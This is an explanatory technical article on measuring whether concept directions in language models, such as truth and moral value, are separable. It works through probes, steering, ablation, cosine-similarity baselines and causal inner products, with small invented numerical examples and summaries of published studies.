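# Measuring whether two concept directions in a neural network are separable

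## Concept directions and four meanings of "separable"

A concept direction is a vector (a list of numbers) that represents a concept, such as truth, sentiment or moral value, inside a neural network. Some directions track the concept, which means a researcher can recover the concept's value by comparing the vector with the network's internal state. Others control it, so adding the vector to the internal state changes how the network behaves. Loosely, two concepts are separable if a person can work on either one without disturbing the other. Researchers use "separable" for several properties, and a pair of directions can have one but lack another.

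Separability matters in practice for truth and moral value. Suppose an engineer shifts a language model's internal state along a truth direction so that the model stops treating an outdated medical claim as true. The engineer wants the model's moral judgments to stay the same, but the edit may change them too if the truth direction overlaps with the direction for moral value. Similar side effects do occur between other concepts. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, asked the small open model Qwen2.5 7B to rate sentences from −10 to 10 for grammar alone. The model gave −3.77 to the grammatically correct sentence "I abandoned my children at a rest stop because they were being difficult", and 9.29 to a sentence about paying for clean water that contained a grammatical error. Human raters gave the two sentences 8.22 and 4.95, respectively.

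### Activations and the linear representation hypothesis

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each token position it holds a vector, a list of usually thousands of numbers, and updates it layer by layer. The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation. Activations are points in the activation space, which has one dimension for each number in the vector. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer adds its output to a running activation vector called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model scores each token in its vocabulary by taking the dot product of the final activation and that token's unembedding vector. A higher score makes the token more likely to come next.

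The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, so (1, 2) · (4, −1) = 4 − 2 = 2. Two vectors at a right angle have a dot product of zero. When one vector has length one, the dot product is the distance the other extends along it, called its projection.

The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks encode concepts as directions in activation space. Much of its appeal comes from a 2013 finding that, in word vectors, "king" minus "queen" was close to "man" minus "woman", suggesting a consistent offset between male and female words. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, because its defenders can say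 that any counterexample is not one of the features it covers. The survey therefore recommends specifying the model, layer, feature and dataset that a claim concerns. How the feature is defined, for example, can change the result. In a network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear classifiers distinguished black stones from white with only 62 to 75 percent accuracy, but distinguished "my stone" from "your stone" with 99 percent accuracy.

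Separability does not follow from the hypothesis. An n-dimensional space can hold at most n mutually perpendicular directions. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) gives the example of three independent concepts in two dimensions, whose directions cannot all be perpendicular, so an intervention on one will affect others. A model that represents more concepts than it has dimensions must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition.

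### Extracting a direction

Both common methods start from two sets of sentences that differ in the concept. For moral value, Cho and colleagues wrote 48 sentences about admirable acts, such as hiding a hunted child at home for over a year, and 48 about terrible ones, such as faking a missile attack to provoke nuclear retaliation. For truth, *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) used short factual statements built from fixed templates. The example below shows how the methods work on four statements of that sort, using invented activations with two entries instead of thousands.

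| Statement | True? | Activation | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The city of Chicago is in Canada. | no | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| The city of Toronto is in Canada. | yes | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| The Spanish word "fruta" means "goat". | no | (2, −1) | 2 | 0 |
| The Spanish word "carne" means "meat". | yes | (4, −1) | 4 | 2 |

In these numbers truth adds (2, 0) to the activation, and a change of topic from cities to Spanish adds (2, −1).

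The difference of means is the average activation on the positive examples minus the average on the negative ones:

d = μ⁺ − μ⁻ = (3, −0.5) − (1, −0.5) = (2, 0)

It recovers exactly what truth adds, because each topic appears equally often among the true and false statements and so cancels out. Dividing d by its length gives the unit vector d̂ = (1, 0).

A linear probe is a classifier with one weight for each entry of the activation. In the usual form, logistic regression, the probe computes

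probability of "true" = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

where x is the activation, w the list of weights and b a constant. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit the labels. With these four statements the weights settle along (1, 2), and the last column of the table shows why: along that direction the topic contributes 2 − 2 = 0, and every true statement scores 2 while every false one scores 0. The difference of means does worse as a classifier here. It gives the same score to the true statement about Toronto and the false one about "fruta".

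The difference of means has its own weakness, because it also captures anything else that differs between the two sets. If only the Chicago and "carne" statements remain, it becomes (4, −1), which combines truth and topic. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns of this contamination by factors that co-occur in the data. If the true statements in a training set tend to describe nicer things than the false ones, the resulting "truth direction" will include some moral value even before any testing.

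The labels "belief" and "value" may also overstate what these directions measure. Marks and Tegmark used only simple, uncontroversial statements, and they concede that they cannot tell a direction for truth from one for "commonly believed". Cho and colleagues' moral direction tracks how good an act is in the model's representation, and they leave open how that relates to what a model chooses to do.

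### Steering, ablation, and the difference between reading and writing

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activation while the model runs:

x ← x + c d

The number c sets the strength, and a negative c pushes the other way. Ablation removes the part of the activation that lies along the direction:

x ← x − α (d̂ · x) d̂, with α = 1

Ablation sets the projection onto d̂ to zero. With α = 2, the projection keeps its size but changes sign. Cho and colleagues used this "double ablation" because ordinary ablation did not reliably change the models' moral ratings, and they are not certain why it didn't.

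We can steer the Chicago statement by adding the difference of means, which moves its activation from (0, 0) to (2, 0), the activation of the true statement about Toronto. If we instead steer along the probe's weights, just far enough for the probe to give the score of a true statement, the activation moves to (0.4, 0.8). The probe now classifies the statement as true, but none of the true statements has an activation like this, and the later layers of the network may not respond to the change. The probe's weights, (1, 2), give a reading direction, which we project activations onto to recover the concept. The difference of means, (2, 0), is a writing direction, the direction in which activations move when only the concept changes. The angle between the two directions in this example is about 63 degrees.

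Brain researchers met this problem first. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, describe two recording channels, one with a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat and one with the heartbeat alone. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second channel from the first, so a good classifier gives both channels equally large weights, although the second contains no brain signal at all. A surgeon who took large weights as a guide to where a brain function sits could cut in the wrong place. For classes with the same spread, the relation between the two directions has a simple form:

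w ∝ Σ⁻¹ d

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within each class, a table of how their entries vary together. Marks and Tegmark prove that logistic regression finds this w, given unlimited data. Reading and writing directions coincide when Σ⁻¹ stretches d without turning it.

How closely the two directions align in real models depends on the case. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) used both methods to extract a sentiment direction from the first layer of GPT2-small. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) looked for directions that lead a model to the right answer in the larger models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their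 probes' weights did not point along the difference between the classes, so they steered with class means instead.

The choice of extraction method can greatly affect how well a direction controls the model. Marks and Tegmark extracted truth directions from statements about cities, added them to the activations of false statements about Spanish words, and measured how far the model moved towards answering "TRUE". A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model labels the false statements true as confidently as it does true ones. In LLaMA-2-13B the difference-of-means direction scored 0.77 and the logistic-regression direction 0.13, although the two classified the Spanish statements about equally well. In the larger LLaMA-2-70B they scored almost the same, at 0.58 and 0.55. A report that a "truth direction" is or is not separable from moral value is therefore hard to interpret without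 knowing which kind of direction was used.

### Four meanings of "separable"

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed. Language and gender are causally separable, since "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine" cover all four combinations. A change from English to French and a change from English to Russian are not, because a word cannot undergo both. Truth and moral value are causally separable, at least for statements about what people did. "Jonas Salk developed a polio vaccine" is true and describes a good deed, and replacing "polio" with "smallpox" makes it false but still about a good deed. "John Wilkes Booth shot Abraham Lincoln" is true and describes a crime, and replacing Lincoln with George Washington makes it false but still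 about a crime. Even when two concepts are causally separable, researchers have to test whether a network's vectors for them are separable too, and they might mean any of four things by that.

**The directions stand at a right angle.** An angle presupposes an inner product, a rule that assigns a number to every pair of vectors and thereby fixes lengths and angles. The general rule is

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ M v

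where M is a symmetric matrix that gives every nonzero vector a positive length, and the ordinary dot product is the case in which M changes nothing. The choice needs stating because a model's behaviour does not settle it. Park and colleagues point out that one can stretch and skew the unembedding vectors, apply the compensating change to the final activations, and leave every output probability exactly as it was, while the angles between directions change. (Their own proposal is a causal inner product, under which causally separable concepts are perpendicular by definition.) Once M is fixed, the claim is easy to refute: extract both directions again from fresh sentences, several times, and see whether ⟨u, v⟩ stays away from zero by more than the scatter between attempts.

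**Neither concept can be read with the other's probe.** To test this, one trains a probe on truth and scores it on moral labels, then does the reverse. Accuracy reliably above or below chance in either direction refutes the claim, since a probe that is consistently wrong also carries information. The test sentences must vary truth and moral value independently, as the Salk and Booth statements do. Otherwise a truth probe could score well on moral labels because the true statements were also the morally good ones. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, ran this kind of check on sentences labeled for voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. In two small language models, each probe did well on its own concept and no better than chance on the others.

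**Moving one concept leaves the other unchanged.** The test is to steer or ablate along the truth direction and measure how much the reading of moral value changes. This change is called the cross-effect. A cross-effect clearly larger than the one from a random direction of the same length refutes the claim. For a whole set of concepts, Mueller and colleagues report selectivity, which is the size of the effect on the target divided by the summed sizes of the effects on all the others. A score of 1 means the side effects together are as large as the intended effect. The claim has to be tested both ways, because one concept can affect another more than it is affected in return. In the experiments of Cho and colleagues, interventions on moral value affected judgments of grammar and price more than the reverse.

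Only an intervention can measure this kind of separability, so it can't be inferred from either of the previous two. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) infers it from orthogonality when it defines disentanglement as "Different feature directions are orthogonal, so changing one leaves the others untouched". Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on causal claims about neural networks, object to the corresponding inference from probes. An accurate probe shows that activations are associated with a concept, but it doesn't measure what happens when someone changes the activations.

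**Joint interventions have additive effects.** Let Δ(A) be the change in some reading when one steers concept A alone, Δ(B) the change when one steers B alone, and Δ(A, B) the change when one steers both in the same run. Additivity, which Mueller and colleagues call disjointness, requires

Δ(A, B) = Δ(A) + Δ(B)

Two interventions are additive if their joint effect on a reading equals the sum of their separate effects. The readings are log-odds, the logarithm of a probability divided by its complement, because effects on probabilities get compressed near 0 and 1. A joint effect that differs from the sum by more than measurement noise refutes the claim of additivity. Additive interventions can still have substantial leakage. Suppose steering truth raises the reading of moral value by 0.5, steering moral value raises it by 2, and steering both raises it by 2.5. The effects are additive, even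 though steering truth changes the reading of moral value. Additivity lets an engineer who has measured each intervention separately calculate their combined effect, and the engineer may be able to choose the second intervention so that it cancels the side effect of the first.

### Concepts that need more than one dimension

Some concepts do not fit on a single line. The counterexamples that Lee and colleagues collect include the days of the week, which language models arrange in a circle, and the numbers in addition problems, which lie along a spiral. Such concepts require a subspace instead of a single direction. A subspace here is the set of all points one can reach by combining two or more directions, such as the plane that contains a circle.

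The four tests also apply to subspaces. If the columns of a matrix U are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, ablation becomes x ← x − UUᵀx, steering adds any vector from the subspace, and a probe returns several numbers instead of one. A right angle now means that every vector in one subspace is perpendicular to every vector in the other. A test that takes a single vector from each concept can therefore miss a real overlap. For example, the floor and wall of a room contain many pairs of perpendicular lines, one in each, but they share the edge where they meet.

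How many dimensions a concept needs is an empirical question. For sentiment, one seems to be enough. Tigges and colleagues took pairs of film-review phrases with opposite sentiment and swapped part of the activation between them in the model Pythia-1.4b. Swapping along one learned direction reversed the model's sentiment prediction in 53.5 percent of cases, compared with 49.0 percent for two dimensions and 39.4 percent for three. Moral value is more likely to need several dimensions. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that their moral vector may combine more than one feature, because morality may itself be made up of different concerns and because moral wrongs are also unpleasant to read about.

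## Cosine similarity between two directions

The quickest way to compare a truth direction with a moral-value direction is to measure the angle between them. Cosine similarity is the cosine of that angle:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u. It runs from −1 for opposite directions, through 0 for a right angle, to 1 for the same direction, and the lengths of the vectors make no difference. For the difference of means (2, 0) and the probe's weights (1, 2) in the earlier example, it is 2 / (2 × √5) ≈ 0.45.

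If an engineer steers a model by moving an activation c units along u, the activation's projection onto v changes by c × cos(u, v). With a cosine of 0.2, moving the activation 10 units along the truth direction changes its projection onto the moral-value direction by 2. This holds only at the layer where the engineer adds the vector, since later layers can amplify the change or undo it.

### The random-direction baseline

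Random pairs of vectors often have cosines of 0.5 or more in two or three dimensions, but in thousands of dimensions almost all are close to perpendicular. If we rotate the space so that u points along the first axis and scale v to length one, their cosine is the first entry of v. The squares of v's d entries sum to 1, and all the entries have the same distribution, so each square averages 1/d. Each entry is also equally likely to be positive or negative, so the cosine of two random directions has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1/√d.

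For d = 4096, a common size in models with about eight billion parameters, the cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 1/64, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.2 is almost 13 standard deviations from zero, and the probability that two random directions reach it is below one in 10³⁰. If u and v have a cosine of 0.2, they are therefore almost certainly related. They are still mostly different, because the angle between them is 78 degrees and only 4 percent of v's squared length lies along u.

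This baseline assumes that a direction is equally likely to point anywhere. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) derives the shrinking spread for independent vectors centred on zero. Activations in real networks are usually not centred on zero, and they vary much more in some directions than others.

### High-variance dimensions

*Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports that in UniAR, a model that handles both text and images, two random text activations from the middle layers had an average cosine of 0.75. Even a text activation and an image activation averaged 0.65.

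A few large entries can produce a high cosine on their own. The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, but without their first entries they would be perpendicular. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, studied this problem in nineteen models that turn sentences into vectors. In GPT-2, a single entry accounted for 41 percent of the variance, and random sentences had a mean cosine of 0.996. When Parupudi removed the dominant directions, cosine tracked similarity of meaning much better in the models whose variance was concentrated in a few directions, and little changed in the others. Removing those directions also discards any other information they carry, and it amounts to choosing a different inner product.

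A difference of means avoids part of the problem, because the subtraction cancels any offset that the positive and negative examples share. But it does not equalise the variances. If sentences differ mostly along a few dimensions, the random error in both directions will lie mostly along those dimensions too, and the two can line up by accident far more often than 1/√d suggests. For random vectors with the same covariance as the activations, the standard deviation of the cosine is roughly 1/√k, where k is the participation ratio:

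k = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … + λ_d²)

Each λ is the variance along one of the activations' principal axes. If all the variances are equal, k = d. If a few axes account for most of the variance and k is 100, the standard deviation of the cosine is 0.1, so a cosine of 0.2 is only two standard deviations from zero.

### Estimation noise

Researchers estimate each direction from a limited number of sentences, so every direction contains some random error. Independent errors pull cosines towards zero. Let r be the reliability of a direction, meaning the cosine between two estimates of it from separate samples. Then, approximately,

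observed cosine = true cosine × √(r_A × r_B)

*The Illusion of Robustness* (2026) uses the same formula for correlations, in a study of how irrelevant context changes models' answers.

Two estimates of the same concept direction can have a low cosine even when each classifies well. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026), in *From Stories to Features*, extracted difference-of-means directions for 1,036 pairs of opposites, such as honesty and deception, from synthetic stories. With eight stories on each side, a typical direction ranked a positive story above a negative one 81 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the model. But two directions for the same concept, extracted from different stories, had a cosine of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories on each side, the cosine rose to 0.91–0.93. The Spearman-Brown formula for n times as much data, nr / (1 + (n − 1)r), where r is the original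 cosine, predicts this increase for sixteen times as many stories.

As the number of stories grows, a direction classifies well before its cosine with other directions becomes accurate, because the estimation error is spread over thousands of dimensions. The error is nearly perpendicular to the difference between any two stories, so it rarely changes which one scores higher, but it adds a lot to the vector's length, which lowers the cosine. If two concepts have a true cosine of 0.5 and each direction is estimated from eight stories with a reliability of 0.43, the expected cosine is 0.5 × 0.43, or about 0.22. A researcher could then report that the concepts are nearly separate, even though moving activations along one true direction would shift them half as far along the other.

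Noise can also raise a cosine when both directions come from the same sentences, because they may share some of their errors. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) measured this kind of inflation when comparing the geometry of two small models. Using the same sentences for both raised their agreement by 0.035.

### Layer, token position and contrast set

Researchers can find quite different directions for the same concept depending on where and how they look. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compared seven types of training prompt for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Some prompts ended with the model's answer, and others stopped just before it. Steering vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86 across prompt types, although no type steered clearly better than the rest on average. The thesis suggests that producing an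 answer token and producing the text after it require different computations.

Wording seems to matter less when the token positions stay the same. Scherbakov and colleagues put their stories into five prompt formats but always averaged activations over the story's words. The resulting directions had average cosines between 0.92 and 0.97. A fair comparison of truth and moral value should therefore take both directions from the same layer and the same kind of token position.

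The choice of negative examples also affects cosine similarity. If researchers use the same neutral texts as negative examples for every concept, the directions all share a part that reflects how the concept texts in general differ from the neutral ones. Gangloff (2026), in *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure*, studied directions for mathematical concepts such as groups, rings and trees. With a single set of baseline texts, the average cosine between concepts was between 0.68 and 0.84. Gangloff removed the shared part by subtracting the average over all the concepts instead.

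### Which baselines to report

Shuffled labels give a better chance level than 1/√d. A researcher randomly swaps "true" and "false" within each pair of sentences, extracts a direction from the shuffled data, and records its cosine with the moral-value direction. After a thousand repetitions, the spread of these cosines shows how large a cosine can arise without any information about truth. Because these directions come from real activations, the spread reflects the activations' high-variance dimensions. The researcher can then report the actual cosine in units of that spread, much as the study of image and text steering divides each cosine by the standard deviation of its baseline.

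Split-half reliability shows how high a cosine could have been. The researcher divides the sentences into two halves, extracts the same concept's direction from each, and computes the cosine between the two directions. *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) does this for sentiment with 100 pairs of sentences on 25 topics, averaging over 100 random splits. All pairs on a topic stay in the same half, since shared topics might otherwise make the halves agree. The study also checks whether the sentiment direction overlaps with a direction for sentence length.

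The measured reliability then replaces 1 as the ceiling. If one measure has a reliability of 0.80 and the other 0.90, noise limits their agreement to about 0.85. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) applies this rule when it compares directions for missed cases and false alarms. Researchers can estimate the true cosine by dividing the observed cosine by the ceiling, but *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* also reports the raw value because dividing by a low ceiling amplifies noise.

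A third comparison is with the directions for unrelated concepts. If truth and moral value have a cosine similarity of 0.2, and truth and verb tense do too, the overlap probably has little to do with morality. The unrelated directions have to come from the same kind of data and the same method, or they will not have the same distortions.

### Moral foundations in OLMo models

*How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* shows how much these baselines can change the interpretation of a cosine similarity. Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained linear probes for six kinds of moral content: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. These categories come from Moral Foundations Theory, a psychological account of what people base their moral judgments on. Each probe was trained on 32 pairs of sentences, one moral and one neutral, matched for length, structure and topic.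 The main model was OLMo-2 1B, an open model whose activations have 2,048 entries.

The average cosine between the six probes' weights ranged from 0.22 to 0.27 across layers, and the cosine was positive for every pair. A larger OLMo model and one with a different architecture gave similar results. Reblitz-Richardson calls this pattern "integration", meaning that the model distinguishes the foundations but their directions share a common moral component. Cosines near 1 would have meant that the model detects only moral content in general, and cosines near 0 that it represents the foundations in unrelated directions.

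The study also reports an effective dimensionality of 5 at every layer, meaning that five principal components are needed to cover 90 percent of the variance among the six foundation directions. Five is the maximum possible because the calculation first subtracts the average direction, and six random directions also score about 5. As Reblitz-Richardson acknowledges, the result rules out only a collapse into one moral direction.

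The case for a shared component rests on the cosines, and here the comparisons help:

| Six directions in OLMo-2 1B, layer 7 | Mean cosine |
|---|---|
| Unrelated concepts, each with its own matched neutral sentences | 0.013 |
| Moral foundations, each with its own matched neutral sentences | 0.24 |
| Non-moral concepts, all with the same neutral sentences | 0.53 |

(The moral figure is an average over resampled data, and the full data gave 0.26.) The unrelated concepts were sentiment, register, grammaticality, tense, number and topic. Their low average means that the method does not produce a positive cosine by itself. Using a common set of neutral sentences does produce one, and in the last row the unrelated concepts overlap twice as much as the moral concepts did.

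However, I would not yet conclude that the shared component is moral. Moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged, and Reblitz-Richardson did not compare emotional but non-moral sentences with matched neutral ones, which would control for this. The six unrelated concepts were also chosen to have little in common, and concepts from any one category, such as six kinds of weather or six kinds of sport, might have positive cosines too.

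The size of the overlap also depends on the method. At the first layer, the mean cosine was 0.22 between the probes' weights and 0.41 between differences of means from the same sentences. The choice of sentences may matter even more. Reblitz-Richardson extracted the six directions again in OLMo-2 7B from thirty short scenarios that other researchers had written and validated. The old and new directions for the same foundation had cosines of only 0.07 to 0.21, while different foundations within the original dataset had cosines of about 0.4 by the same method, though at another layer. Some of the disagreement is estimation error, because five scenarios per foundation give noisy directions. Still, it would be risky to treat any of these vectors as the model's direction for care or loyalty.

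### Perpendicular directions with the same effect

A cosine near zero does not establish that two directions do different things, because even two directions for the same concept can be nearly perpendicular. Gangloff compared each mathematical concept's difference-of-means direction with the direction that most increases the score of the concept's name. In a model with seven billion parameters, the cosines ranged from −0.06 to 0.11, with a median of 0.02, while unrelated directions would typically give about ±0.017. For emotions, the average cosine was 0.06, which is well above chance but still nearly perpendicular.

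In a more extreme case from 2024, a researcher began with a layer-8 steering vector that made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, a small chat model, answer in Python code. The researcher then trained a second vector to produce the same layer-16 activations as the original while staying perpendicular to it, then a third perpendicular to both, and so on. Roughly the first 800 vectors made the model write code, although every pair had a cosine of zero.

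A commenter later reran the experiment and found that at layer 16, the different code-writing vectors produced nearly parallel activations, while random vectors produced activations with low cosines. The commenter's explanation is that the layers in between do not preserve angles, so perpendicular changes at layer 8 can become almost the same change at layer 16. This is partly true by construction, since the researcher had trained the vectors to match at layer 16, but the training did not guarantee that hundreds of perpendicular solutions would exist.

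All 800 vectors could contain a little of one true "code direction". The squared cosines between any direction and a set of mutually perpendicular vectors sum to at most 1, so the vectors' typical cosine with the code direction can be at most 1/√800, or about 0.035. The chance level in this model's 2,048 dimensions is 0.022. A long enough vector could therefore make the model write code even if its cosine with the code direction looked like noise. The later vectors were about 20 units long, compared with 7 for the original, and those that the researcher shortened to 7 stopped working. Vectors 20 units long may also push activations into regions that ordinary text never reaches, in which case they are weak evidence of how the model normally represents code.

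### Steering vectors are not uniquely identifiable

Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, give a general argument that behaviour cannot pick out a single steering vector. For a small push of strength α along v, the model's token scores change approximately linearly:

scores after steering ≈ scores before + α J v

J is the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each token's score changes per unit change in each entry of the activation. Suppose some vector n has no effect on the scores, so J n = 0. Then J(v + n) = J v, and steering with v + n has the same effect as steering with v. Since n can have any length, infinitely many vectors pointing in different directions have this effect.

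The cosine between two vectors is unreliable when researchers know the vectors only by their effects, because it can change while the effects stay the same. Suppose two steering vectors are perpendicular and have length 1, and a third vector n, of length 3, is perpendicular to both and can be added or subtracted without changing the model's behaviour. Adding n to both steering vectors changes their cosine from 0 to 0.9, while adding it to one and subtracting it from the other changes the cosine to −0.9.

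The proof covers only steering at one layer, within the range where the linear approximation holds. It also requires J to have rank below d, since otherwise no such n exists. J could have full rank, because a model's vocabulary is usually much larger than the dimension of its activations. J also changes from prompt to prompt, and n must have no effect on the output for any of them. As evidence, Venkatesh and Kurapath report that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's activations vary appreciably in only about 60 of their 4,096 dimensions. But they used 200 prompts, which can reveal variation in at most 199 dimensions, and they concede that they did not check whether J maps the directions with little variation to zero.

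They also tested the idea on this model and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, using steering vectors for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness. They added random perpendicular vectors to each steering vector and had classifiers score the resulting text for the trait. The difference in scores averaged 0.12 standard deviations for Llama and 0.13 for Qwen, and by convention anything below 0.2 is negligible. In another test, they compared the difference of means with the first principal component of the activations. The cosine between the two ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, but the trait scores never differed by more than about 0.25 standard deviations.

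These results are weaker than they look because two vectors will give similar scores whether both work or both do very little. With fifty random perpendicular vectors per trait, the average difference exceeded 0.2 in three of the ten combinations of trait and model. In a test across different kinds of prompts, it reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness, which Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute to noisy classifiers.

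The token scores raise a more serious problem. For truthfulness in Qwen, steering moved the scores by a distance of 113, and adding a perpendicular vector of the same length moved them by another 118. Venkatesh and Kurapath emphasise that replacing the steering vector with a random one moved the scores by 166, so the addition had only 0.71 times the effect. But the replacement also moves the activation √2 times as far as the addition does, so we would expect a ratio of 1/√2, or 0.71, if the perpendicular vector affected the scores just as much as the steering vector. The other four traits in Qwen had ratios between 0.67 and 0.73. The ratios in Llama were lower, from 0.47 to 0.68, so perpendicular vectors had a smaller but still substantial effect there.

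So the experiments support a narrower claim than the proof does: a coarse score for a trait cannot identify one direction as the cause, even when the model's outputs differ in other ways. A difference of means is unambiguous in one sense, because the sentences determine it completely. Its cosine with another difference of means is well defined and describes how activations vary with those sentences, but it doesn't show what the later layers do with either direction.

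## Causal inner products

Cosine similarity uses the ordinary dot product. Two directions that overlap under the dot product can be perpendicular under Park and colleagues' causal inner product, so an engineer comparing the directions for truth and moral value could get different answers depending on which inner product they use.

### Why training does not fix the angles

A language model turns its final activation x into a probability for each word y:

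P(y | x) = exp(x · γ(y)) / Σ exp(x · γ(y′))

Here γ(y) is the word's unembedding vector, and the sum runs over every word y′ in the vocabulary. (The argument treats every word as a single token.) The vectors affect the probabilities only through their dot products. If we multiply every unembedding vector by an invertible matrix A, and every final activation by A⁻ᵀ, the transpose of A's inverse, the dot products stay the same:

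(A⁻ᵀx) · (Aγ) = xᵀA⁻¹Aγ = x · γ

Both versions of the model have the same training loss, because the loss depends only on the probabilities, but the angles between their unembedding vectors can differ greatly. In the invented example below, A has the rows (1, −1) and (0, 1), and the final activation changes from (2, −1) to (2, 1).

| Word | Original unembedding vector | After multiplying by A | Score in both models |
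|---|---|---|---|
| king | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| queen | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 |
| roi | (1, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| reine | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 |

In the original model, changing the gender adds (1, 0) and changing the language adds (1, 1), so the two directions have a cosine of 0.71. In the second model the directions are perpendicular, even though both models always produce the same text.

The argument concerns only the training objective. Park and colleagues suggest that a model's random starting point, or some side effect of the training procedure, might still favour unembedding vectors that spread about equally in all directions, in which case the ordinary dot product would work reasonably well.

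### A reading and a writing direction for each concept

Park and colleagues define a concept W by pairs of words that differ only in W, such as "king" and "queen" or "roi" and "reine" for gender. The concept has an unembedding representation r if the difference between the unembedding vectors of every such pair is a positive multiple of r. This is a reading direction, because the denominators cancel when we compare the probabilities of two words:

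log [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = x · (γ(queen) − γ(king)) = a (x · r)

The positive number a varies between pairs of words, but r is the same for all of them. A linear probe trained on text could learn something other than r. For example, if French texts were disproportionately about men, a probe for language might pick up some information about gender, while the difference between "king" and "roi" would not.

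A concept's embedding representation s is a writing direction in activation space. In a pair of contexts such as "He is the monarch of England," and "She is the monarch of England," the second makes the female word more likely and leaves the odds for every causally separable concept unchanged. The concept has an embedding representation s if, for all such pairs, the second context's final activation minus the first's is a positive multiple of s.

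A short lemma connects the two. For any concept Z that is causally separable from W:

s_W · r_W > 0 and s_W · r_Z = 0

Adding c s_W to the activation, with c positive, changes the log-odds for Z by c (s_W · r_Z). By definition, this change must be zero, so s_W · r_Z = 0. The log-odds for W must rise, so s_W · r_W is positive.

In the original model of the table, r is (1, 0) for gender and (1, 1) for language. The writing direction for gender must be perpendicular to (1, 1), which gives (1, −1). Adding (1, −1) raises the score of "queen" by 1 relative to "king" and doesn't change the score of "roi" relative to "king". Adding the reading direction (1, 0) instead raises both scores by 1 relative to "king".

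The lemma does not require the two reading directions to be perpendicular to each other. A causal inner product is any inner product that makes them so, for every pair of causally separable concepts. If M is its matrix, then M r_W has a zero dot product with every separable r_Z and a positive one with r_W. Those are the lemma's conditions for s_W, and they determine s_W up to its length as long as W and the concepts separable from it span the whole space. The matrix therefore converts reading directions into writing directions:

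s_W = M r_W

This is useful because it is easy to list pairs of words that differ in one concept, but hard to find pairs of prompts that do.

### Estimating the inner product from the vocabulary

In principle, one could extract directions for thousands of concepts and solve for M. Park and colleagues avoid this by using only the unembedding vectors. They assume that if we draw a word at random from the vocabulary, with every word equally likely, its values on two causally separable concepts are uncorrelated. For example, if we learn that a random word is French, we know little more about whether it refers to a man or a woman. The same two concepts may well be correlated in ordinary text, where some words are far more common than others.

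Suppose a causal inner product exists and d mutually separable concepts span the d-dimensional space. Let G be the matrix whose columns are their reading directions, scaled to length one under M.

1. The columns are perpendicular and have length one under M, so GᵀMG = I, and therefore M⁻¹ = GGᵀ.
2. The writing directions are the columns of MG. Since the concepts are uncorrelated across the vocabulary, GᵀM Cov(γ) MG is a diagonal matrix. Call it D⁻¹.
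3. From step 1, GᵀM = G⁻¹, so Cov(γ) = G D⁻¹ Gᵀ.
4. If D is the identity matrix, Cov(γ) = GGᵀ = M⁻¹.

This gives the formula that Park and colleagues use:

⟨u, v⟩ = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

The formula amounts to whitening the unembedding vectors and then taking ordinary dot products.

Step 4 is a choice, because a symmetric matrix M has d(d + 1)/2 free entries and making d concepts perpendicular imposes only d(d − 1)/2 conditions, one per pair, which leaves d free parameters. Setting D to the identity means that every concept varies by the same amount across the vocabulary. Park and colleagues say they have no principle for preferring this choice. Other choices would keep the d concepts perpendicular but change the angles between other directions. The existence of a causal inner product is also an assumption. If a model represents more than d mutually separable concepts, their directions cannot all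 be perpendicular, so an exact causal inner product cannot exist.

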